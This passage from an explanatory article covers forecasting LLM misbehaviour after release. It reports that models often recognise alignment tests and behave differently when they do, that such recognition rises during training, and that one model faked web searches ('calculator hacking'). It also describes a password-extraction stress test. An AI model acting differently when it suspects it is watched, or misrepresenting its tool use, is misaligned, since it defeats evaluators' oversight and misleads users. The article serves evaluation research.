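OpenAI found a much sharper separation between tests and real use in its own data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts from several kinds of test and from ChatGPT. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. For a yes-or-no classifier, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97. The model's reasoning mostly referred to obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the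 model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can classify a transcript as a test or real use when asked may not consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound, assuming that the models answer honestly. The reasoning that a model writes before answering gives a lower bound. The share of samples in which GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested ranged from 1.2% to 26.8% across the different kinds of alignment test used by Williams and colleagues, which check for behaviour such as deception. In real conversations the share was 0.018%.

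Such reasoning can become more common during training. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, gives a rise from 20% to 80%. The two results come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show which company's model was more likely to recognise that it was being tested.

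There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Li and colleagues cite several experiments, including one in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which altering a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour. They also note, citing the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If a model doesn't mention a test, that is therefore only weak evidence that it mistook the test for real use.

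### Testing on resampled conversations

One remedy is to draw test prompts from real traffic. Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is a forecast of the rate after release, and OpenAI can later compare this forecast with the actual rate.

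The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 classified the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's usual tests also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. The usual tests consist of prompts that had previously caused failures, so they are a deliberately skewed sample.

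Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a naive forecast that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation did so for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

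To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations that users had started with GPT-5.4. Any difference between these replies and those in production had to come from the simulation, for example from software tools that worked differently. Comparing the new replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the older conversations isolated the effect of changing the prompts. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors so, as with the failed join, the problem was mainly how the system produced the records rather than who was using it. Without the simulation's faults, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

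Agents are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using OpenAI employees' coding sessions. A third model was given a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the second model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool responses. Random guessing would give 50%, although a better classifier might still find a difference.

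Privacy limits which conversations a developer can use. The ChatGPT study included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. If people use temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, the forecast provides little information about those questions.

The prompts also come from past users, so they leave out any new kinds of work that a more capable model may attract. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time.

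Rare failures may not appear in the sample at all. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. It would occur about 100 times in a service with a billion conversations.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025 tries to predict the worst failures from less serious ones. Each test prompt gets a score for how close the model came to failing, such as a transformed probability of a harmful reply. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score τ often falls along a straight line:

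log(share of prompts scoring above τ) ≈ aτ + b

If one prompt in ten scores above 2 and one in a hundred scores above 3, the line predicts that one in ten thousand will score above 5. The prediction holds only if the rarest prompts follow the same pattern. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models, even though the test and deployment prompts came from the same collection.

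In an appendix, Schwarzer and Niekum tested how changing the mix of prompts affects forecasts. They told a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to keep a password secret, and used five kinds of prompts to try to extract it. The forecast used 44 prompts of the mildest kind, while the simulated deployment had 891 prompts of the other four kinds. The average squared error, in powers of ten, was 13.83, compared with 3.08 when both sets had the same mix. Judging by the square roots of these figures, a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 5,000 instead of about 60. With the changed mix, the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

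A simple correction, fitted on other passwords with the same change in mix, reduced the error to 1.18, or a factor of about 12. Retraining the model to make its failures easier to forecast reduced it to 0.46, or a factor of about 5. The researchers acknowledge that both methods needed examples of the deployment prompts, so the experiment doesn't test an unforeseen change. It also used one small model and an artificial task.

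In the appendix on theory, Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two distributions can be extremely close in KL divergence and Wasserstein distance while their worst cases are arbitrarily far apart. If one prompt in a million is of a new and dangerous kind, the total variation is only about 0.000001, but a deployment with a billion prompts will contain about a thousand such prompts.

### When the training data are secret

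Most of the measurements in earlier sections need records from both P and Q. A company that buys access to a commercial model has its own users' requests, but usually no sample of the training data. It can label some of the model's answers to estimate the risk in deployment, R(f, Q), but it can't train a domain classifier, estimate density ratios or divide a loss of accuracy between changed inputs and changed labels. If the model does badly on insurance claims, the company can't tell whether the training data contained no insurance claims, too few, or many with wrong answers.

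Secrecy about training data also makes good results harder to interpret. A high score on a public benchmark may mean the model can solve such problems, or that the developer trained it on the benchmark's questions. Without the training data, an outsider can look for signs of memorisation but can't rule it out.

Mansour and Heckel found that text a model generates freely can be used to estimate how much of its training text came from each source. They did this with a classifier trained on the original sources. The classifier can only choose among those sources, so it would assign text from a private archive to whichever one the text most resembled.

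They also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave unusually similar answers to one public set of prompts, which they take as a hint that DeepSeek's training data included GPT-4o's answers to those prompts. Another possible explanation is that both models learned from similar public text.

Outsiders usually lack the provider's chat logs too. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute by having three OpenAI models continue 100,000 of its conversations. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat predictions ranked two models correctly 64% of the time, which is better than guessing. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may be a worse substitute for another company's traffic. Developers can also train on WildChat, as UserLM-8b was, and outsiders have no sure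 way to tell whether a given model was trained on it.
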